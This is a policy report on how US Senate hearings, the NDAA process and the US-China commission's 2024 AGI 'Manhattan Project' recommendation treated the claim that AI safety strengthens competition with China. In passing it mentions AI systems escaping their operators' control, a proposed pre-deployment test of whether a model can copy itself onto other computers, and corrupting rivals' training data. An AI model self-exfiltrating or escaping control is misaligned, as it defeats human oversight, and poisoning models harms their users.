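# How Congress and the US national-security establishment received the argument that AI safety helps the United States compete with China

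## The argument, the institutions and how to tell whether an idea was adopted

The safety-as-competitiveness argument is that measures making artificial intelligence safer or more secure also strengthen the United States against China. Advocates, researchers and some AI companies have made this argument to Congress, the Pentagon and the White House since 2023. Officials there already cared about staying ahead of China, and many assumed that safety rules would slow American companies, so people who wanted the rules tried to show that safety would strengthen the industry.

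"Safety" in this debate mostly means preventing severe harm from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The usual worries are help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and systems that escape their operators' control. Bias and copyright are separate issues, though opponents of regulation often group them with safety.

### Four versions of the argument

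The version of the argument that spreads most easily in Washington is about theft. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so China could erase a US lead by stealing them. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, that AI companies measured their security against that of ordinary startups, could barely keep out amateur hackers, and would soon face China's Ministry of State Security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* makes the same case to intelligence professionals, but focuses on models that companies use internally and have not yet released.

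Even perfect security around a model's weights would stop only one kind of leak, though. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) list several others in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Companies publish their methods. Rivals also train their own models on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese firms used for this purpose, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sometimes a product launch is enough for rivals to follow. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, when it launched in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same type four months later.

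Another version of the argument is that testing speeds adoption because soldiers and customers will not use a system they cannot trust. This idea predates the current debate. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) recounts that President Trump's 2020 order on AI in government tied adoption to public trust. The argument has some force because China may compete hardest in putting AI to use. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander expects China to accept somewhat weaker models and try to win on factories, robots and drones. But his essay also gives opponents of regulation a strong argument. Alexander thinks Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses, could frighten small users away from AI altogether. If he is right, the reliability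 argument supports testing a model at its developer much better than it supports requiring paperwork from everyone who uses it.

An AI accident could also hurt the industry, because governments overreact after catastrophes. Alexander compares what a modest AI disaster might do to the industry with what the attacks of September 11, 2001 did to aviation. He thinks safety rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1 percent to the cost of training, but nobody knows how far such rules would cut the risk.

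Theft, unreliability and accidents are reasons to race more carefully, but loss of control is a reason to doubt that winning is worth anything past a certain point. An AI system that its makers cannot control would harm them whichever country they were in. Arbel and Tokson compare deploying a superintelligent system before anyone can align it with human interests to stockpiling nuclear weapons before inventing safety protocols. Officials who take this risk seriously may end up wanting to stop racing.

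Proponents also differ on how much they claim. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, claims in *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* that there is "no real tradeoff" between safety and national security. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argues more narrowly that testing costs little compared with training. Alexander argues that current safety bills cost so little that no one can yet tell whether they help or hurt the American position.

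### The opposing argument

Safety rules slow American developers down, which helps China. Engineers can't improve models while they are writing safety reports. Testing a model before release means soldiers and customers get it later, and Chinese competitors have no reason to wait as well. Even proponents of the theft version of the argument describe the American lead as narrow. If AI systems come to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might compound into a large one, so a short delay could do more harm than its length suggests. Small rules also tend to be followed by bigger ones.

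Senior people in both parties accept at least the premise, and Arbel and Tokson, who reject it, have collected examples. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that a country behind on AI will be behind in everything else. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, slowing AI development risks ceding ground to rivals who understand its importance.

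Alexander gives the best numerical reply. He estimates that the dangerous-capability tests in recent state bills would cost a large developer about $25 million, or a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the cost nearer 1 percent, and he allows another 1 percent for the next round of demands. With that 2 percent total, an American developer able to train a model 10 times bigger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times bigger. Chips matter far more by this estimate. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States will add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continues, and only about twice as much if Washington lets American firms sell China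 advanced chips.

The reply has two weaknesses. The percentage depends on the cost of training, so the same tests would take up ten times the share for a model that cost a tenth as much to train. Opponents also worry more about delay than about money. Disclosure rules and company-run tests may cause little delay, but licensing, which requires a developer to get government permission to train or release a model, could cause months of it, and Alexander's calculation doesn't include that.

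### Six elements

The proposals that advocates brought to Washington sort into six elements:

1. Protection of models and labs from theft by spies, hackers or insiders.
2. Export controls, meaning rules that require a government license to sell listed goods, such as advanced AI chips, abroad.
3. Testing of models for dangerous abilities or unreliable behavior, before companies release them or before the government uses them.
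4. Preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In practice this means committees, forecasts and plans.
5. Binding duties on developers, from publishing a safety policy and reporting incidents up to licensing.
6. Slowing down, alone or by agreement with other countries, and cooperating with China on safety.

An official who fully accepts the opposing argument can still support theft protection, export controls and AGI planning, because none of these has to delay an American model by much. Binding duties and a slowdown directly conflict with that argument, while testing conflicts with it only if companies have to wait for the results.

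Supporters of cooperation have nonetheless tried to make it sound competitive. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) appeals to American self-interest, arguing that unsafe AI anywhere concerns the United States and that China builds some of the most advanced systems. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, proposes joint research and incident reporting without shared laws, modeled on US-Soviet work on nuclear safety. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, present an AI deal as part of President Trump's legacy as a peacemaker. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that if China has caught up, both countries should race less.

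### What each institution can do

At a congressional hearing, a committee questions invited witnesses and publishes the record. Hearings are not binding, but they give advocates access to the people who write bills, so it matters who is invited. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 5 witnesses at AI hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, while academia's fell from 26 percent to 15 percent.

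The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sends Congress recommendations, which, like hearings, have no legal force. A member must turn a recommendation into a bill before it can become law, and most AI bills fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 221 proposed in Congress in 2024 and 4 that passed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), fewer than 30 of the hundreds introduced since 2017 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those enacted were provisions in defense authorization or spending acts.

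Much of this history concerns the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress passes every year. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened through the NDAA, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The act for fiscal year 2025 (FY2025) was the 64th in a row. Because the NDAA is almost certain to pass, members try to attach bills to it that would fail alone.

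The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process describes the steps. The president sends a budget request around early February. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings, and each then writes a bill in markup, where members debate and vote on amendments. Mac Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House committee, says its full markup takes twelve to twenty hours, all open to the public. The Senate committee mostly works in closed session. Each chamber can add amendments on the floor, sometimes hundreds of them. Negotiators, mainly from the two committees, then settle the differences in conference, and both chambers vote on the resulting report without amending it. Instead of holding a formal conference, the chambers can trade drafts until their texts match.

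AI proposals face obstacles at two points on this route. In the House, a member whose amendment touches another committee's territory typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving its claim to review the amendment. A rule on how companies sell AI to the public would probably need such a letter, while a rule on how the Pentagon buys AI usually would not. Later, in conference, a few negotiators can drop a provision that a whole chamber has passed. Sometimes the only official record of a dropped provision is an entry under "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted," a heading that a companion Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025) explains. Other proposals never make it into the bill. The FY2025 act gave the National Security Agency's existing AI Security Center a basis in statute but, as Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported, left out a bill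 to authorize a national AI research resource.

The NDAA authorizes spending, but a separate appropriations act has to provide the money. The committees can also put instructions to officials in the reports that accompany their bills. Those instructions have no legal force, but agencies generally follow them.

An executive order needs no vote and binds federal agencies with the force of law, but the next president can cancel it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI included reporting requirements for advanced models. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and Stanford HAI (2024) has stopped updating its tracker of the order's implementation. Agencies can drop their own rules almost as quickly. The Commerce Department issued a rule on worldwide AI chip exports in January 2025 and had dropped it by May.

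### Four levels and a test of cause

An idea can succeed at four levels: officials repeat it in speech, a member of Congress writes it into a bill, Congress enacts it or a president orders it, and agencies carry it out. These levels do not always come in sequence. For example, an agency can begin testing models by agreement with companies even if Congress has not acted.

Agencies carry out enacted measures less often than outsiders tend to expect. In late 2022, Lawrence and colleagues looked for public evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements in two executive orders and one statute on AI, and could verify fewer than 40 percent. Agencies may have done some of the remaining work out of public view, and compliance has since improved. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 19 of 24 major agencies posted their AI compliance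 plans on time. Still, when Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AGI planning committee by April 1, 2026, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026) found no public sign of it by June 30, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce one.

A measure can also reach the last level for reasons unrelated to the safety-as-competitiveness argument. In October 2022 the Commerce Department cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from much of the equipment for making them. The department wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programs and military planning, and it also cited surveillance and other human rights abuses. The rule came weeks before ChatGPT's release, when the campaign to persuade Washington that safety was a competitive asset had hardly begun. Many people who worry about AI safety now defend such controls, so a simple tally would wrongly count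 the rule as their greatest victory.

There is a good case that the argument influenced a measure, rather than merely coinciding with it, if advocates proposed the measure before its sponsors took it up and the sponsors gave a safety reason for it. The case is poor if neither is true.

Mixed answers are harder to interpret, because people in Washington choose their reasons to suit the audience. Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'* reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, defended China provisions in the FY2026 act as a way to stop American money from "funding our adversaries." That may have been his only motive, but advocates of AI safeguards also argue this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for such safeguards, gave only economic and national-security reasons in its statement backing a chip-sales provision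 in a Senate defense bill, according to MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. Alexander cites a *Washington Examiner* article that traced some of the strongest bills on American AI supremacy to "effective altruists," members of a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. When supporters of a measure give no safety reason, that is therefore evidence against the safety argument's influence but doesn't rule it out, and the order of events is better evidence.

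## Senate hearings from 2023 to 2025: from licensing to winning the race

In 2023 senators from both parties asked witnesses how the government might license powerful AI models. By May 2025 they were asking company executives how the United States could stay ahead of China. Most of the people who brought up China in 2023 also wanted safeguards, whereas the executives in 2025 cited competition with China while asking for as little regulation as possible.

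Four hearings show the change:

| Date | Senate committee | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| April 19, 2023 | Armed Services, cybersecurity subcommittee | Jason Matheny (RAND), Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Josh Lospinoso (Shift5) |
| May 16, 2023 | Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| July 25, 2023 | Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
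| May 8, 2025 | Commerce, full committee | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |

These four hearings can illustrate a change, but they are too few to measure it. According to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the July hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, and House committees held their own hearings on China. The four hearings had 13 witness seats in total, far fewer than the number of witnesses Stanford HAI counted in 2025 alone.

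### A pause had almost no support

In the spring of 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the senior Republican on the Armed Services subcommittee, brought up the proposal at an April hearing. He said the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, 2023). He asked the witnesses whether rivals would ever stop too, and what would happen to the United States if it slowed while Congress worked on policy.

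None of the three witnesses backed a pause. Matheny, RAND's president and a former White House official, thought a verifiable international agreement was "close to impossible," and he wasn't sure what the United States would do with the time. Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different five months and 29 days into a pause. He also worried about whose AI the rest of the world would use, since China already required its generative models to reflect socialist values. Lospinoso, whose company works on cybersecurity for weapons systems, expected adversaries to keep developing AI and the United States to lose its say over the ethics of the technology.

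But Matheny also made the day's best argument for a pause on competitive grounds. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, had asked what kept the witnesses up at night. Matheny said he feared AI-designed cyberweapons and bioweapons, most likely made with a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips. The strongest argument for a pause, he said, was that American labs needed to fix their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. This is the theft version of the safety-as-competitiveness argument, used here to support slowing down. No senator followed up. The transcript records technical problems at that point, and the chairman, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, then a Democrat, moved on to a question about data management.

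A month later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the Judiciary witnesses the same question. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally." Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. He preferred audits and safety tests to a fixed delay. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, doubted that a pause was practical.

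Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, was among the Senate's strongest supporters of regulation, but he too rejected a pause. He said adversaries were moving ahead, so he supported safeguards but not "a flat stop sign." Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, soon said more bluntly, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed that a pause wasn't realistic.

Before Booker spoke, Marcus had drawn a distinction in his answer to Blumenthal that the pause debate had mostly missed. He said the United States had to keep doing research to keep up with foreign rivals, but a company didn't have to release a new system to 100 million people at once. It could start with a million or ten million and find the problems while they were still small. Competition with China is a strong objection to stopping research but a weaker one to a staged release, at least if the race is mainly about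 who can build the best model. If the race is about who puts AI to use fastest, a staged release also hurts US competitiveness.

### In April 2023, China was a reason for licensing

The Armed Services subcommittee remained open to regulation despite the rejection of a pause. Manchin asked what Congress should learn from its failure to set rules for the early internet, and Matheny answered that the country needed "a licensing regime." He explained that someone could steal and misuse a model that American developers had built for harmless purposes. He wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, including with foreign competitors, and to require security guarantees before anyone deployed them.

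The rest of his list was more detailed, and most of it had to do with keeping American technology out of the wrong hands:

- strong export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, with licenses for harmless uses of chips that someone could slow down remotely;
- mandatory reports to the government on large computing clusters, training runs and models, under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense;
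- Pentagon contracts that oblige cloud companies to check who their customers are before those customers train large models;
- Pentagon contracts that oblige AI developers to protect their models from theft;
- research on controls built into chips, which would prevent the development of large models without safeguards, and on general methods for testing a system's safety before deployment.

Matheny also wanted the government to study how to break other countries' models, for example by corrupting their training data. He told Rounds that guardrails were an important part of keeping the American lead, because democratic allies were looking to Washington for guidance and a country known for safety would win friends. This was nearly the full safety-as-competitiveness argument, five months after ChatGPT's release. Its weak point was the claim about allies, for which Matheny offered no evidence.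 The theft argument needed less support, because everyone in the room already assumed that China would steal what it could.

The company witnesses supported regulation in general but spent most of their testimony on other subjects. Sankar said AI wasn't viable without trust and that he would welcome a regulatory approach. He described current models as brittle because they look superhuman on familiar tasks but become "moronic" just outside them, so developers need to test where they fail. But he thought the Pentagon would learn this mainly by using AI, and he wanted it to spend at least 5 percent of its budget on capabilities that would terrify adversaries. Lospinoso thought regulation was necessary because technical controls alone would not stop misuse. He compared AI to the internet, whose builders put function first and left later generations to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on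 security.

The senators were receptive. Manchin asked the three witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days. Schmitt said the only choice was to lead or not to lead, then asked what regulation could do to limit the damage. At the end, Rounds, who is a pilot, compared AI to an autopilot that also decides where to go. Matheny replied that the systems were still co-pilots in training and that the government should develop a licensing regime so that they would earn a pilot's license, and Rounds agreed.

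That polite yes came at the end of a hearing and shouldn't count for much. Rounds gave his clearest praise to Matheny's call to let talented foreign scientists stay in the country. Still, Matheny had told a defense subcommittee that licensing would help against China, and nobody there had objected that it would help China instead. One of his requests became policy that October, in the reporting requirements of President Biden's order. The timing is consistent with Matheny having influenced the order, but it doesn't prove that he did.

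### Altman asks for a license

Senators at the May hearing asked about a much wider set of problems, including elections, jobs, children, copyright and local news. Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, mentioned classified briefings on threats from adversaries, but said the subcommittee would not deal with national security that day.

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, shows that Altman proposed licensing in his opening statement, before anyone asked him about it. He suggested that the government combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then compared AI to nuclear power, which a federal commission licenses, and asked whether Altman's tools should be licensed. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman answered. He also agreed that an agency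 should be able to take away a company's license and put it out of business.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted specifics. He asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license.
2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment. One such test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
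3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

Altman was asking for government approval before release, but only for the most powerful systems. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used for training, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source developers from licensing.

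Marcus also supported an agency. He wanted it to review products as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, with power to recall them afterwards. Montgomery did not think the country needed a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Graham found it hard to understand why she saw no need for an agency when she agreed the technology was transformative. Later, when Booker questioned her, she conceded that she could imagine a need for something like a specialized agency.

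Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." Several of his colleagues were more skeptical of creating an agency, mainly because they worried that it would lack competence or be captured by the industry. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies meant to oversee them, and he preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency without money and scientific expertise. Kennedy suggested that Congress might enthusiastically regulate a technology it did not understand.

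Only Altman said that an agency might help China. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had decided that Congress needed an agency, asked what dangers it should guard against. Altman said the agency could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress," and could burden small companies with rules that only large ones could afford. He wanted an agency and was listing problems to address in its design, but an opponent could have used his point about China as the main objection to creating one.

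Graham drew nearly the opposite lesson from China, treating its AI research as a reason American rules would be insufficient, not a reason to avoid them. He got Altman to agree that China was doing AI research, then said that an international system would never work properly without dealing with "the China part of it." Altman thought the United States had leverage because of its position in the chip supply chain, and he pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global standards. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into their models. He asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open societies, and whether Europe's approach to regulation was the right one to follow.

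### The consensus in July 2023 and a rebuttal in 2024

By July, Blumenthal believed the two parties were close to agreement. At that month's hearing, recorded in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called for licensing of companies engaged in high-risk AI development, testing by outside parties or preferably by a new government body, and limits on uses such as nuclear warfare. He mentioned that China apparently agreed AI should not control nuclear weapons.

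Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House the week before. Blumenthal called the commitments vague and unenforceable, but he also used them to answer the worry about innovation, reasoning that security testing could not be so harmful to companies that were willing to promise it. This is only partly convincing, because a company can drop a voluntary test when a competitor gets close, while a legal requirement would make it keep testing even when delay would hurt it most.

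Senator Josh Hawley listed his priorities for legislation as workers, children, consumers and national security. He said he had no interest at all in the companies' profitability and that his nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. Foreign competition was one of several concerns for him. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by his office, reports that he questioned the witnesses about protecting AI supply chains, Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms and the movement of AI-related jobs overseas.

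Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a case for safety that did not depend on rivalry with anyone. He described short-term dangers such as bias and misinformation, medium-term dangers from the misuse of models that are good at science, and long-term dangers from autonomous systems that might threaten humanity. He focused on the medium-term dangers because they were both near and severe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and the company was concerned that AI could let many more people carry out a biological attack. Beating China would not remove this danger, because an American terrorist with an American model would be as dangerous as a foreign one.

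Blumenthal and Hawley continued to work together and wrote bills that would bind AI developers. Meanwhile the objection Altman had mentioned in passing, that regulation would give China the lead, became more important. Supporters of an agency had hardly needed to answer it in May 2023, but in September 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, disputed it in testimony before the Senate.

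### "Winning the AI Race"

By the time Altman returned, Republicans had taken control of the Senate and Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the Commerce Committee. In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Cruz said the hearing would help find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain." At the hearing, PBS reported, he warned that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

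Matheny had cited the same Chinese goal in his April 2023 opening statement, which proposed chip controls, mandatory reporting and security rules for AI developers. Cruz's hearing, by contrast, was about moving faster. The goal can support either policy, depending on whether the main danger is that China steals American models or that American companies move too slowly.

The witnesses agreed with him. All four represented companies that sell AI, chips or computing power, whereas each 2023 panel had included at least one person from a university or research institute. Axios (2025) reported that they pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support. PBS reported that all four asked for simpler policy on AI projects and fundraising, and that Altman stressed investment in infrastructure and energy.

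Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also talked about a race, so the Republican majority does not fully explain the change. She urged faster adoption of American AI around the world, according to the committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. Unlike Cruz, she saw a role for government standards in this. In her questions, published in the committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), she compared AI to electricity and connected standards with moving fast. This modest version of the safety-as-competitiveness argument did fairly well. When she asked the executives for a yes or no on whether the country needed standards developed with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes.

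Altman answered: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

This was a big change for Altman, who had told Graham that his products should need a license. NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and it cannot shut a company down. The two answers aren't perfectly comparable, since Graham and Kennedy had asked about rules for powerful models and Cantwell asked a quick general question about standards. But reporters who covered the hearing described the same change. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that the executives urged a hands-off approach and that Altman's posture had shifted notably, and Fortune (2025) contrasted his testimony with his earlier proposal for an agency to license and audit models.

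Altman could defend both positions without contradicting himself. In 2023 he had warned that a badly designed agency might help China. The American lead looked safer then than it did after DeepSeek's quick follow-up to o1, so by May 2025 any delay probably seemed riskier. Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Marcus had warned in 2023 that heavy rules could keep small competitors out, which would have made licensing more attractive to a market leader than to a company with rivals close behind. It isn't possible to tell from public testimony which of these reasons mattered most to Altman.

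The defense based on China, however, leaves out Altman's original reason for licensing. He told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was needed because AI was approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), opens with OpenAI's mission to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and models had become much more capable since the earlier hearing. By his 2023 reasoning, licensing had therefore become more necessary, even if a smaller lead over China had also strengthened the case against it.

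## The 2024 commission call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed a government-funded program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to race to AGI. The commissioners attached no safety or security conditions. As far as the public record shows, Congress never created the program, and a year later the commission's public recommendations no longer included it. Officials, however, kept comparing other efforts to the Manhattan Project.

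### The commission and its first recommendation

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, through that year's defense authorization act, to study how trade with China affects American national security. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its 12 members, who hold hearings, receive classified and unclassified briefings, and report every year. Their recommendations sometimes become law. For example, a 2018 statute included many of their 2017 proposals on screening foreign investment, according to the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025).

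All 12 members voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which drew on six hearings and 59 witnesses. They made 32 recommendations, picked out ten as the most important, and put the AGI program first. The ten don't follow the order of the report's chapters, so the commissioners seem to have put the program first on purpose. But they voted on the report as a whole, so we can't infer from the unanimous vote how many of them cared about AGI.

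The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It named two specific steps:

- Congress would let the executive branch sign broad contracts, lasting several years, with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies "and others," and would provide the money.
- Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem."

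A DX rating gives an order the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. The act lets the government mark a contract as a priority order, which suppliers generally have to accept and fill before ordinary business. Most priority orders carry a lower rating, called DO. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programs of the highest urgency, such as nuclear missiles. If a hospital, a tank factory with a DO rating and an AGI data center with a DX rating all needed the same type of large transformer, and the manufacturer could finish only one this year, the data center would get it.

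The rating would not increase the supply of transformers, so other buyers would wait longer. The added delay would depend on what counted as part of the "AI ecosystem," which could mean chips alone or include cooling equipment and power plants. The commissioners didn't define the term or estimate the program's cost.

The commission defined AGI inconsistently. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains," then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system that only matched people would meet the first criterion but not the second, so Congress would have had trouble telling when the program had succeeded.

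Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that it could work through government contracts with AI companies. The commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch. Kuiken pointed out that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. But the Army directed the Manhattan Project and controlled who knew what, while the commission's version could have been much closer to a very large government purchase.

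### No safety condition

The recommendation does not require anyone to test the AGI, protect its weights from theft or show that people could control it. Critics who read all 32 recommendations found no mention of AI safety, alignment or evaluation.

The commissioners addressed safety and espionage in their recommendations on other subjects. They asked Congress to have its auditors investigate the safety-testing certificates of consumer products and medical devices from China. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the AGI proposal, also recommends keeping China-based investors off the boards of American companies in strategic technologies, partly to reduce corporate espionage. This is close to the theft version of the safety-as-competitiveness argument, but the commissioners did not apply it to the AGI program, even though the program's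 results would have been a valuable target for theft.

The chapter discusses AI safety mainly as a matter of diplomacy. China had joined the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, backed a nonbinding UN resolution in March 2024 and met American officials in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks. The commissioners described this engagement as "surface-level" because China had shown little willingness to limit military uses of AI. They did not say what American developers should do about the same risks.

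The section on China's military comes nearer to the argument that reliable AI is an advantage. The USCC listed reasons why Chinese commanders might hesitate to trust AI with important decisions:

- China has little data from real wars with which to train its systems.
- An enemy could corrupt the training data.
- An AI system could push leaders into hasty decisions during a crisis.

American commanders would have most of these problems too, so the commission's own analysis gave it a good reason to ask for reliability testing in the AGI program.

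However, the commission also warned that China's strict rules on testing chatbots before release could hold back Chinese AI. Regulators require companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that a chatbot gives "safe" answers. Companies must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. That is a fair concern about censorship rules, but it is weak evidence of how burdensome it is to check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

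### Was China racing to AGI?

On the day the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day that the report contained no evidence for the claim. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its almost 800 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

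The AI chapter contains plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead the world in AI. In 2017, the government adopted a plan to do so by 2030. The USCC cited an estimate that state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion since 2014. In 2023, ministries set a target of raising China's total computing power by about half within two years. But wanting to lead in AI is different from running a program to build AGI. The "AI+" initiative that China's premier announced in 2024, for instance, was meant to spread digital technology through traditional industries.

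Other evidence in the chapter suggests China was behind. The commission found that the United States led in most components of AI, including chips, computing power and models. Alibaba's chairman had said in April 2024 that Chinese firms trailed American ones by at least two years. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models, and the head of Baidu complained that having so many wasted computing power. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have concentrated its scarce chips in a few places.

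Lovely also cited the 2017 plan as evidence against the commission. In it, China set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion renminbi by 2030, about $138 billion at the exchange rate the commissioners used. One market forecast put the American AI market at $224 billion in 2030. That target suggests ordinary industrial growth, whereas some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person every year.

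This part of the critique is weaker, because almost everyone's views on AI changed after 2017, and a plan published before ChatGPT is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. When a reader raised this objection, Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find any evidence was better evidence than the plan. That answer is reasonable but not decisive, because the commission receives classified briefings and puts some of its findings in a classified annex.

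Lovely also found that the commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model," though it is a company. The same reader thought these errors were irrelevant, since people can get the details of AI wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. That is true, but the commission was asking Congress to trust its judgment on a very technical question, and the mistakes are a reason to trust it less.

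By February 2025 the commissioners had a better argument than Helberg's. In January DeepSeek had released R1, which came much closer to the American models than the chapter's estimates had suggested. Kuiken told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This argument for the program holds even if China isn't racing to build AGI, as long as the first country to have it would gain a great deal and warning of China's progress would come late.

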